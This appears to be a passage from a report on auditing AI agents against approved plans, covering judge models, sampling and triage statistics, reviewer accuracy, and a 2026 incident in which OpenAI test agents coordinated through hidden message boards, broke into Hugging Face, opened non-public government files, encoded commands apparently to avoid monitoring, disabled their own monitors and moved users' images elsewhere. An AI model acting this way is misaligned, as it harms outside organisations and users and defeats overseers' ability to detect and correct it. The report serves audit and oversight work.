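An auditor can also use a model to write the rules. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and then checks traces against them. The model is allowed to extract only rules that the instructions state explicitly. Separate judges check the agent's messages and the order and arguments of its actions, among other things. The overall score can't exceed the lowest score on the most important checks, so high scores elsewhere can't hide a serious failure.

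The AgentPex evaluation covered 424 simulated customer-service runs by three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). Of the 723 violations recorded for this model, 449 were cases where it wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited but which seldom did any harm. The o4-mini model, which had a better overall score, changed customers' accounts without verifying their identity in seven instances. An auditor who applied the five questions would investigate those seven and note the 449 in a single line.

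Sharma and colleagues similarly ask whether such disobedience is a fault or a feature. One instruction required agents to use a calculator, but Claude sometimes added the numbers itself. If the total is right, the customer loses nothing, but the company can no longer rely on the rule. Sharma and colleagues suggest that instructions should separate requirements from advice, and an approved plan could do the same.

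The check for false alarms was small. People reviewed 13 reported violations and found them all genuine, which would not be surprising even if one report in ten were false. They also compared ten extracted rules with the instructions. Nine were accurate, but the tenth omitted the condition under which it applied. An error like that could make a judge penalise correct behaviour in every run.

AgentPex also predicts a plan from the customer's request and lowers the agent's score for departing from it. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate flight bookings but lost marks for not looking them up again afterwards. Nobody had approved the predicted plan, so an audit should use the approved plan instead. The extracted rules are best treated as a draft for the approver to correct.

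### Errors that judge models make

Some traces are too long for the judge's context window, as 23% of the TRAIL software traces were for GPT-5.4. Even when a long trace fits, the judge often identifies the kind of error but not where it happened. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a much older model, on 143 TRAIL traces, using a short description of each step. GPT-4o came within two steps of the error in 18% of the traces and never identified the exact step.

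Judging step by step solves much of this but can miss problems that build up over a run. In an example from Madvil and colleagues, step-by-step checks missed an agent's repeated, wasteful calls, which only a check of the whole trace found. A judge that looked at each deletion separately would miss the combined size of two 150-row batches. Ordinary software should keep the running total and pass it to the judge. According to *BabelJudge* (2026), judges also tend to overlook details such as calls to tools that don't exist and wrong argument values, and to prefer longer traces whether or not the extra steps add anything. Software is better at checking those details.

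The agent's explanations can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only the wording of an agent's reasoning could change a judge's verdict from failure to success, and that warnings and scoring guides reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

The obvious response is to hide the agent's commentary, as Anthropic does in Claude Code's auto mode. The model that checks tool calls before they run receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the tools' outputs. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's test results, the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

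An audit can't hide quite as much from the judge. The judge has to see the database's replies, because they include the number of rows deleted. Someone also has to read the agent's closing message, because it is the evidence of whether the agent disclosed the departure. One solution is to work in two passes. First, the judge assesses the actions from the plan and the log alone and records a verdict. Then a person compares the agent's message with what happened.

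Judges can also give persuasive but unfounded reasons. An auditor can require each finding to cite the supporting log entries by number, and a simple program can check that those entries exist and contain the quoted values. A skipped step has no log entry, so the judge should cite the entries it should have appeared between.

When the judge and the agent are the same model, they may make the same mistakes. If the model misread "at most 200 rows" as a limit on each command while acting, it could easily do so again while judging. Mohammadi also lists self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, among the known biases of judge models. Asking the same model several times is unlikely to help. In Mohammadi's tests, a majority vote over three answers cost more and brought no measurable gain.

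A judge from a different developer is a better choice, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. In the AgentPex tests, an OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, extracted the rules and judged the runs. Two of the three agents were also OpenAI models, and both got higher overall scores than Claude. Claude's habit of writing and acting in the same message may explain the difference, but so might the judge's preference for related models. Sharma and colleagues repeated part of their check on the extracted rules with two other models, both also made by OpenAI.

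## Deciding how many runs to review

A company whose agents complete thousands of runs a week can't have people read every trace, so auditors have to choose which runs to review. That choice limits what they can claim about the rest.

### Random samples

The simplest method is to pick runs at random, with every run equally likely to come up. Let *p* be the share of all runs that contain drift. One randomly chosen run is free of drift with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one drifted run is therefore:

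1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one run that drifted from its approved plan, an auditor needs to review 299 randomly chosen runs if 1% of runs drift and 2,995 if 0.1% do. The total number of runs hardly matters, so a company with ten million runs needs about the same sample as one with 100,000.

If the auditor reads *n* runs and finds no drift, a shortcut called the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true drift rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 runs therefore supports the claim that less than 1% of runs drift, but not the claim that none do.

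Random samples are good for estimating how often a problem occurs. If 30 runs in a sample of 1,000 contain drift, the true rate is probably between 2% and 4%, which is precise enough to decide whether the agent needs tighter controls. But a random sample can easily miss a rare disaster. If one run in 100,000 wipes the customer table, a sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including it. Searching the database's own log for large deletions would find that run in minutes.

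These figures are correct only if a reviewer recognises drift whenever they see it. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) adjusts the calculation for reviewers who miss some. If a reviewer catches only a share *s* of the drifted runs they read, the upper limit on the drift rate after a clean sample rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*n* × *s*). To rule out a drift rate of 5%, a perfect reviewer needs 60 clean transcripts, a person who catches 80% of drifted runs needs 75, and a software scanner that catches half needs 120. The adjusted calculation assumes no false alarms.

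The auditor has to draw the sample from a complete list of runs. *AS 2315*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on sampling in audits of companies listed in the US, warns that nobody can find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. A sample of traces can't include a run that left no trace, so the auditor should draw from a list kept by the software that starts the runs. If a sampled item lacks the evidence needed to test it, the standard ordinarily counts it as a deviation. An agent auditor could treat a missing trace the same way when estimating the deviation rate.

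### Automated triage

Software, such as a set of rules or a judge model, can check every run and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 runs contain drift, and the software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 90 runs with drift and 999 without, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged runs contain drift. At ten minutes each, people need about 180 hours to read the flagged runs, compared with about 16,700 hours to read every run.

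Most of the flags are false because harmless runs are common. In a test set where half the runs had drifted, 99% of the same checker's flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that violations are far more common in benchmarks than in real traffic, so the share of correct flags on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in use.

The workload depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

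| Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share that are real | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 190 | 47% | 32 |
| 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 182 |
| 5% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 848 |
| 10% | 10,080 | 0.9% | 1,680 |
| 40% | 40,050 | 0.2% | 6,675 |

The last row shows what could happen if the checker flagged every departure from the plan, assuming that 40% of the runs without drift contain a harmless departure. The 40% may be too low, since the agents that Oota and colleagues tested usually didn't follow their own plans in order.

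*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* starts from the number of runs that people can review and sets the false-alarm rate to match. It cites an earlier study in which people could review only 2% of trajectories, which would be 2,000 of the 100,000 runs in this example. But some checkers can't get their false-alarm rate as low as a company needs. If a judge model scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives 2% of harmless runs a 10, even the strictest threshold, which flags only runs that score 10, will flag 2% of harmless runs.

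The ten runs that the checker missed are much harder to find, because they are among 98,911 unflagged ones. Randomly checking 3,000 unflagged runs would take 500 hours and find an expected 0.3 of the ten, with only about a 26% chance of finding any. If the check found none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged runs, about 99, could still contain drift. The auditor therefore couldn't rule out that the checker had caught only 90 of 189 drifted runs, or 48%.

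Auditors can measure the catch rate with far less effort by seeding deviations, because they know where those deviations are. Seeded deviations cover only the kinds of drift that somebody thought to plant, so a small random check is still worth doing.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published figures from triage on a much larger scale. A model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, monitors the coding agents that OpenAI's staff use. It looks for signs of misalignment, such as attempts to get around restrictions, and doesn't compare runs with approved plans. It reviews the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of a run's completion, and people examine the more serious cases.

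Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (roughly, runs) and escalated about 1,000 of them to people, or fewer than one in 10,000. None were escalated at the highest severity. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms for people to review, so the system must be far more selective than the checker in the example. The real problems it found included agents that had disguised commands by encoding them, apparently to avoid monitoring, and agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet.

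The figures can't show how many cases the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, as well as other cases. This is reassuring about conspicuous cases, but any case that both the monitor and employees missed is in neither count. Employees may well notice the same kinds of cases that the monitor flags, and the comparison would then look good however many less obvious cases both had missed.

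Randomly checking unflagged runs would help only a little at this scale. Finding no problems in 3,000 of them would still be consistent with 10,000 bad runs in every ten million. The absence of cases at the highest severity is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor would detect one.

Coverage was 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The missing 0.1% isn't a random sample, because it came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where agents may behave unusually.

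### Reading every high-risk run

Under *AS 2315*, financial auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, such as one that could by itself contain an unacceptable error. They sample from the rest, which they may first divide into groups of similar items (stratification).

For agents, reviewers should read every run that includes irreversible or high-privilege actions, such as payments, emails to outsiders, permission changes and deletions without a backup. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 runs include such actions, and 60 of the 100 drifted runs are among them. Reading all 2,000 and a random 300 of the others takes 383 hours and finds at least those 60, if the reviewers miss nothing. A purely random sample of 2,300 runs would take the same time and find two or three drifted runs.

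The auditor should sort the runs by what the log shows rather than by what the plan allowed. In the customer-records example, the plan didn't let the agent change permissions, so an auditor sorting by the plan would count a run as low-risk even if the agent had granted itself a permission. If the log shows only that the agent ran a script, and nobody knows what the script did, the run belongs in the high-risk group.

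The auditor should calculate the results for each group separately. Combining them would give 60 drifted runs among 2,300, a rate of 2.6%, which is 26 times the true one because the auditor deliberately read the riskiest runs. The auditor should instead report 60 drifted runs in the high-risk group. If the 300 low-risk runs were clean, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of the other 98,000, or 980 runs, could also contain drift, though each should do less damage.

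An auditor may also want to choose some runs on a hunch. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether staff understand work that AI has done, and gives auditors considerable freedom to choose what to examine. It reserves part of the budget for random or stratified selection, because only audits selected this way can reveal a trend. The paper calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%. If the rate is 1%, the chance is only 16%.

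### When to enlarge the sample

A sample that contains one or two drifted runs is harder to interpret than a clean one. Under *AS 2315*, the auditor first decides on a tolerable rate of deviations. If this is 5% and a sample of 60 contains none, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. If the sample contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is too high. A clean sample is stronger evidence because, if the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no deviations only about 5% of the time, but two or fewer 42% of the time.

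To rule out a drift rate of 5%, an auditor needs to read 59 runs if none drifted, 93 if one did, or 124 if two did. These figures apply only if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. Suppose they instead read 59 runs, find one that drifted, read 34 more, find another, and read 31 more. Each extension gives the agent another chance to pass. If the true rate is 5%, an auditor who extends the sample this way will pass the agent about 9% of the time, instead of 5%.

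Election officials avoid this problem with risk-limiting audits. Auditors check the reported winner against a random sample of paper ballots and keep sampling until the evidence for that winner is strong enough or every ballot has been counted by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner actually lost (Lindeman and Stark, 2012). In one version, auditors start with a score of 1 and multiply it by one number for each sampled vote for the reported winner and by another for each vote for anyone else. They stop when the score is high enough.

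An agent audit could use the same method. Suppose the tolerable rate of drift is 5% and the auditor expects the true rate to be about 1%. The auditor multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) for each clean run and by 0.01/0.05 (0.2) for each drifted one, and may stop as soon as the score reaches 20. If 5% or more of all runs contain drift, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, no matter how often the auditor checks it.

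| Drifted runs found | Runs needed, size fixed in advance | Runs needed, running score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Keeping the option to continue sampling requires reviewing 14 extra runs if the sample is clean. If the score keeps falling, an election audit ends in a full hand count. A company with 100,000 traces would probably do better to suspend the agent and find the cause than to review them all.

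The seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. In another kind of election audit described by Lindeman and Stark, people compare each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of it. With a margin of 10%, a ballot that the machine wrongly counted for the winner adds 14 ballots to the required sample if it contained no valid vote, but 70 if it was a vote for a loser. Errors that understated the winner's margin reduce the sample. Agent audits should not allow a similar reduction, because an unusually cautious run doesn't make up for one that drifted from its plan.

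*AS 2315* also asks auditors to consider the cause of a deviation. They ordinarily need to consider the implications of an irregularity, such as fraud, more broadly than those of a mistake. If an agent carried out a blocked action by another route, the auditor should treat this like an irregularity and search every run for that behaviour, even if the sample as a whole is within the tolerable rate.

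Some practical rules from elections carry over directly:

- **Protect the records first.** Lindeman and Stark warn that without good evidence that the ballots are intact, the audit "might be mere theater".
- **Count the items.** Officials check that the number of ballots in storage matches the number in the results. An auditor can compare the number of traces with the number of runs started.
- **Let nobody predict the sample.** In an audit in Merced County, California, four people each supplied two digits, and a public program turned these into a list of 198 ballots out of 7,120. An agent's developers shouldn't be able to choose which runs the auditor reads, or know in advance.
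- **Pick single items from the whole period.** In a Californian example from Stark (2023), an audit of individual ballots needs about 70 if the reported results are accurate, while an audit of whole batches needs about 26,700. A hundred runs from one afternoon may all share the same fault or all miss it, so they tell the auditor less than a hundred runs from the whole month.

The comparison with elections is limited. An election audit checks who won, which a few misread ballots seldom change, but in an agent audit the whole problem may lie in a single run.

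### How fast and how accurately people review traces

Ten minutes per run is a convenient assumption, and measured times vary widely. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. They took just under four minutes on average, with a soft limit of five. In *Counsel* (2026), people checked errors that judge models had flagged, which is closer to the work in a triage system. They needed about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-analysis run. The annotators who marked every error for Deshpande and colleagues took 30 to 40 minutes per trace, or nearly two hours including verification.

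| Task | Minutes per run | Hours for 1,089 flagged runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the answer is right (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 4 | 73 |
| Assumption in the triage example | 10 | 182 |
| Check flagged errors (*Counsel*) | 20 to 30 | 363 to 545 |
| Mark every error (Deshpande and colleagues) | 30 to 40 | 545 to 726 |

The fastest reviewers were not very accurate. Half of the answers in that experiment were wrong. Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the agent's standard display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that with either display they recognised only 13 of the 24 wrong answers, barely more than the 12 expected from guessing. The new display also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, up from 3.6).

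In an earlier experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising a trace. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between designs, but it suggests that reviewers should check a run against the plan's limits rather than rely on an account of what the agent did.

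These experiments were small, and judging an answer differs from comparing a run with an approved plan. Checking 340 deleted rows against a limit of 200, for example, is surely easier. But if reviewers recognised only 54% of the 90 drifted runs in the triage example, the audit would find about 49 of the original 100.

Reviewers also tend to run the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that showed no outward sign, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. A reviewer who confirms only that the customer-records run finished without an error message makes the same mistake.

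How often reviewers agree depends on what they are asked to judge. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students looked for the step where a long failed run first went wrong. Two students chose the same step 40% of the time, and 38% of the time their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators agreed in 32 of 35 cases on which value a model had carried forward after a faulty tool result. They agreed in only 24 of 42 cases on whether the model had quietly replaced the faulty value. Two raters in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gave the same verdict on 28 of 35 suspected security failures.

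People can do much better than this. In *Hippo* (2026), two annotators agreed on 195 of 200 traces when deciding whether an agent had completed a web task properly or by luck. An auditor should therefore test each question on two people first, as with step labels, and rewrite it if they often disagree.

Fatigue probably makes all of this worse, but there is little direct evidence of how much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can examine and reviewers start to approve things by reflex. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as more cases arrive, so that beyond some point additional cases make oversight worse. Its fatigue curve is an assumption, and according to the paper, no measured curve is known for people reviewing agents' actions. A company therefore has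 to measure for itself how many traces its reviewers can safely handle per day.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the work and recording how many reviewers catch. It also recommends rotating people between tasks, sharing long jobs among several people, and not assigning oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. The planted errors should include subtle ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes blatant defects, which the visible checks expose, from silent ones, which pass those checks. If reviewers catch every blatant error late on a Friday but miss the silent ones, they have probably stopped reading closely.

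### Setting a review budget

A company can work out its review budget in five steps:

1. Decide what rate of drift, *t*, is tolerable in low-risk runs. High-risk runs don't need a rate, because people will read them all.
2. Plant departures in some test runs, and measure the share *s* that reviewers catch and the minutes each run takes.
3. Count the high-risk runs in a typical month.
4. Run the checker on the other runs and count its flags.
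5. Set the random sample of unflagged runs at 3/(*t* × *s*).

Review hours depend on the total number of runs. For example, a company has 10,000 runs a month, of which 200 are high-risk. It tolerates drift in 1% of the rest. Its reviewers catch 80% of planted departures and spend 20 minutes on each run. Its checker has the same error rates as the one in the triage example, and 0.1% of the low-risk runs contain drift.

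| Part of the review | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All high-risk runs | 200 | 67 |
| Flagged low-risk runs | 107 | 36 |
| Random sample of unflagged runs | 375 | 125 |
| Total | 682 | 227 |

This total assumes that reviewers find no drifted runs in the random sample. If they find one, supporting the same claim takes about 590 runs instead of 375, or another 72 hours. The company should choose one of these sample sizes before it starts, or use a running score.

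The catch rate is uncertain too. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted departures, their true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. At 58%, the random sample would have to contain 517 runs.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability. The company therefore needs to take its own measurements for the first steps of the method, and repeat them whenever the agent or the checker changes.

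Suppose the company has only 150 hours a month, enough for 450 runs. Reviewing fewer high-risk runs would be the worst way to save time, though the company could narrow the agent's permissions so that fewer runs are high-risk. A stricter threshold that halved the checker's false alarms would save 16 hours, but the checker would probably miss more drift. Asking reviewers to read faster would lower the catch rate, so the company would need a larger sample to support the same claim.

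If the company keeps the first two parts of the review, it has time to review 143 randomly chosen runs a month. If reviewers find no drift in those runs, the result supports the claim that less than about 2.6% of the unflagged runs contain drift, and the company should report that figure instead of the 1% it wanted. Three months of clean samples would total 429 runs, enough to support the 1% claim as long as the agent, its tools and the kind of work stay the same.

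## How much drift audits catch, how late, and what they miss

A monthly review budget assumes that somebody reads the traces soon after the runs finish. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI instead had to search months of old records for agent actions that nobody had noticed. The results so far can't show how much drift the search missed, but the dates show how long discovery can take and what delayed it.

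### OpenAI's search of its old records

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then began searching the records of its training and test runs for other cases. The records total about 50 petabytes, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, and OpenAI is working back through them month by month. A broad search picks out possible cases, three rounds of AI review narrow these down, and human investigators examine those that remain.

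OpenAI's agent review uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. That is about $3 per processor per hour, so it presumably covers computing but not the investigators' time. OpenAI expects the review to take months and plans to add computing power. Three months at the current rate would cost over $45 million.

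By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. At the end of July, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) listed only four services besides Hugging Face, all from the same incident. A later OpenAI statement, quoted in thezvi's *What Also Happened*, put the number of organisations notified at "dozens". One month into the review, OpenAI had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion but expected to find more cases.

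The total of 100 notified organisations is a poor guide to how much the review catches. OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without permission or disrupted its services, or may have done so, and some organisations may conclude that nothing was wrong. The total also doesn't show how many runs were involved, since one run could affect several organisations and many runs could affect the same one.

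Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* describes activity on external systems that nobody had explicitly requested. OpenAI's investigators search for types of action, such as changing a website or using a password, and then judge each case. An audit against an approved plan instead starts from the steps and limits that a person accepted. If the customer-records agent skipped its backup or deleted 340 rows, it would break its plan, but a search like OpenAI's would probably miss this because nothing outside the company would have changed.

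Each round of narrowing can also lose real cases. If the broad search and the three AI rounds each kept 90% of the real cases that reached them, only about 66% would reach a person. Further rounds would reduce false alarms but couldn't recover a case that an earlier round had dropped.

### How long discovery took

The dates for three of the cases are public.

| | Services Australia | New South Wales bushfire data | Hugging Face |
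|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' access | 18 June | June | 11 to 13 July |
| OpenAI found it | 11 August | 29 September | 20 July |
| Days to find it | 54 | 91 to 120 | 7 to 9 |
| OpenAI told those affected | 10 September | About 1 October | 20 July |
| Days from finding to telling | 30 | About 2 | 0 |

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the Services Australia dates. An agent researching public spending on medicines got into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and opened files, some of which were not public. According to OpenAI, the agent accessed no individual patient records.

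In the New South Wales case, agents accessed non-public historical bushfire data. OpenAI had already notified the state's crime statistics bureau about a different site. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI checked the bushfire case for 48 hours before telling the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.

The volume of records can explain why OpenAI found these cases late, but not why it then took 30 days to tell Services Australia. It may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had opened, though the New South Wales check took only two days. OpenAI had also known for weeks that agents had used a German wiki as a message board before it disclosed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

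The average delay will probably rise as the review continues. If OpenAI finds another June case in December, that case will have taken about six months to find, but an average calculated in October can't include it. A typical delay reported partway through a search like this is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Discovery can be much faster when software monitors a run as it happens. On 20 September an agent in training reached an outside service it should not have been able to reach. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system detected this in about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts is to pause the activity unless responders can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was in that group, the response was far too slow. An audit should therefore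 record when somebody acted on a finding as well as when the software raised it.

### Why OpenAI noticed late

The warning signs in the Hugging Face case began in May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, so detection was slower than it looks in the table.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees such notes, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
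| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation whose agents are using the server as a message board. They let it continue |
| 4 to 5 July | The agents' activity takes the server down. Staff take it offline, save its storage and start repairs |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it |
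| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts a wider investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |

The gap from late May to 20 July was about eight weeks, partly because nobody had set up full monitoring for these runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already used models to monitor many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Other companies could easily make the same exception, because a test seems less risky than real work. But an agent in a test may have working tools and a route to real systems, so companies should monitor tests too.

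The information also failed to reach the people who needed it. By the end of June, two groups of staff had seen agents using the message board. On-call staff decided on 27 June that the evaluation could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. But the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. A shared register of findings, searchable by run and system, might have brought these sightings together. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run.

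The repairs made the evidence harder to see because rebuilding the server cleared the message board. The notes may have survived, since OpenAI had saved the old server's storage, but staff who checked only the rebuilt server would have found an empty board. Staff had treated the problem mainly as a server break-in and made repairs to fix that. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. An organisation that saves evidence before a repair also needs someone to read it before work resumes.

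The lack of a written boundary probably contributed too, though the evidence is indirect. In a cybersecurity test, attacking software is the assigned work, so staff can't identify drift from an attack alone. OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated from each other, but reviewers can't check actions against an unwritten intention. The Standard quotes OpenAI's admission that some models "in retrospect, did not have the ideal restrictions applied". An approved plan could have named the one system the agent was allowed to attack and prohibited notes to other agents. What the on-call staff saw on 27 June would then have been a clear departure from the plan.

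After the September incident, OpenAI found another cause, which was that its monitoring had not given some similar cases the severity OpenAI expected. According to Mediafax, people or software had also misread some alerts. They assumed that an agent had not reached the outside service because it had failed to get the information it was looking for, but it had sent requests there. Dropping failed calls from a trace before matching it to the plan is the same mistake. The auditor should check separately whether the agent made the attempt, whether the request got through, and whether the agent got the information.

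### What METR reconstructed

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately from OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, appeared on 26 August 2026, the same day as OpenAI's. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

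Each trace showed only one agent reading and writing notes, so an auditor would have had to combine the traces to see that hundreds of agents were working together. Even at one minute per message or file, a person would need nearly 1,200 hours to read 70,000 of them.

The investigation also changed the explanation for the agents' behaviour. In early August, a letter to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) described the intrusion as an attempt to steal an answer key. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI likewise found that most agents already had the answer but wrongly believed that the scoring required more. Either motive would produce much the same tool calls, so investigators had to rely on what the agents wrote while they worked to tell the two apart. Those writings are better evidence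 than an agent's later apology, but they don't prove what caused the behaviour.

OpenAI worked with METR and Redwood on the assessment, so the outside investigators presumably relied on records that OpenAI gave them. They could judge those records independently, but they probably couldn't find an action that OpenAI had never recorded. Hugging Face's own records are therefore a useful second source. The letter from the attorneys general cites Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 actions. That count can't confirm METR's count of messages, because the two measure different things, but an auditor could try to match the individual actions to OpenAI's traces.

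According to OpenAI's analysis, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents most involved had also done an unusually large amount of reasoning. Reviewers could therefore add runs on tasks that no agent has completed, and runs that go on far longer than usual, to the group they always read.

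One agent also wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized", and others refused to take part because they considered it unethical. Searching traces for such remarks takes little effort and might have exposed the whole affair early. But relying on it alone is unsafe, because an agent may cross a limit without comment, and training agents against such a search could teach them to leave the remarks out.

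### Which kinds of drift an audit can catch

For planning an audit, it is more useful to sort drift by how much evidence someone must put together to see it than by what the agents did, which is how OpenAI sorts its cases. OpenAI's categories range from bypassing access controls to "agent spam" (unwanted posts on other people's websites).

| Where the drift shows | Example | What can find it |
|---|---|---|
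| In one action | The agent grants itself a permission | A rule that software applies to every call |
| Across one run | The agent deletes 150 rows twice, against a limit of 200 | The whole trace, with running totals |
| Across many runs | A job approved for one run a week runs forty times | Runs grouped by approval, account or target |
| Nowhere in the agent's logs | A script changes rows without going through the gateway | The changed system's records, or a complaint |
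| Nowhere, because the plan allowed the harm | The agent deletes a duplicate that held a customer's request not to receive sales calls | Complaints and checks on outcomes |

Audits are best at catching drift that is visible in a single action, if the log includes the action's arguments and the plan sets a limit on them. A general search of the logs still takes more judgement than a check against a plan. OpenAI's investigators, for example, have to decide whether anyone intended an agent to open a particular government file, but if a plan lists the permitted sites, software can find every visit to any other site.

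To detect drift across a run, auditors need the full trace, including failed calls. This drift includes skipped steps, because auditors can't tell from any single entry that a backup is missing. An audit that samples individual tool calls instead of whole runs will miss most of this drift.

An auditor looking for drift across many runs has to compare runs that may each look fine. Suppose a manager approves a weekly quality check in which the agent reads up to 500 customer records. A fault in the scheduling software starts the job forty times in one week, and the agent reads 20,000 records. Every trace conforms to the plan, so reviewing a sample would find nothing, but counting the runs under each approval identifier would reveal the fault at once.

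*OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) describes a possible example. The alleged scans were spread over three months, or roughly 175 a day. An auditor might well mistake one request to a public data site for ordinary research, but thousands of requests to the same site should attract attention. To find such patterns, the auditor can list the outside addresses that the agents contacted most often and any that many agents started to contact in the same week.

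Auditors can't find drift in logs that don't record it, even if the logs are tamper-evident, so they have to compare the logs with other records, such as the list of jobs that ran. In October 2026 OpenAI reported several cases in which agents had launched software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). Outsiders may notice drift first. The Wikimedia Foundation, for example, has reported unapproved edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated.

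Harm that the plan allowed doesn't count as drift, so the audit will correctly report that the agent complied. A manager may then wrongly conclude that nothing went wrong. Catching this kind of harm requires checking outcomes separately, for example by tracing a sample of customer complaints back to the runs that affected those customers.

Vague permission makes it hard to tell drift from permitted harm. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports, citing the BBC, that OpenAI found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and transferred it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data. OpenAI accepts that this permission did not cover what the agents did, but an auditor who checked only whether users had consented would have passed every case.

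### Where an audit still helps after irreversible harm

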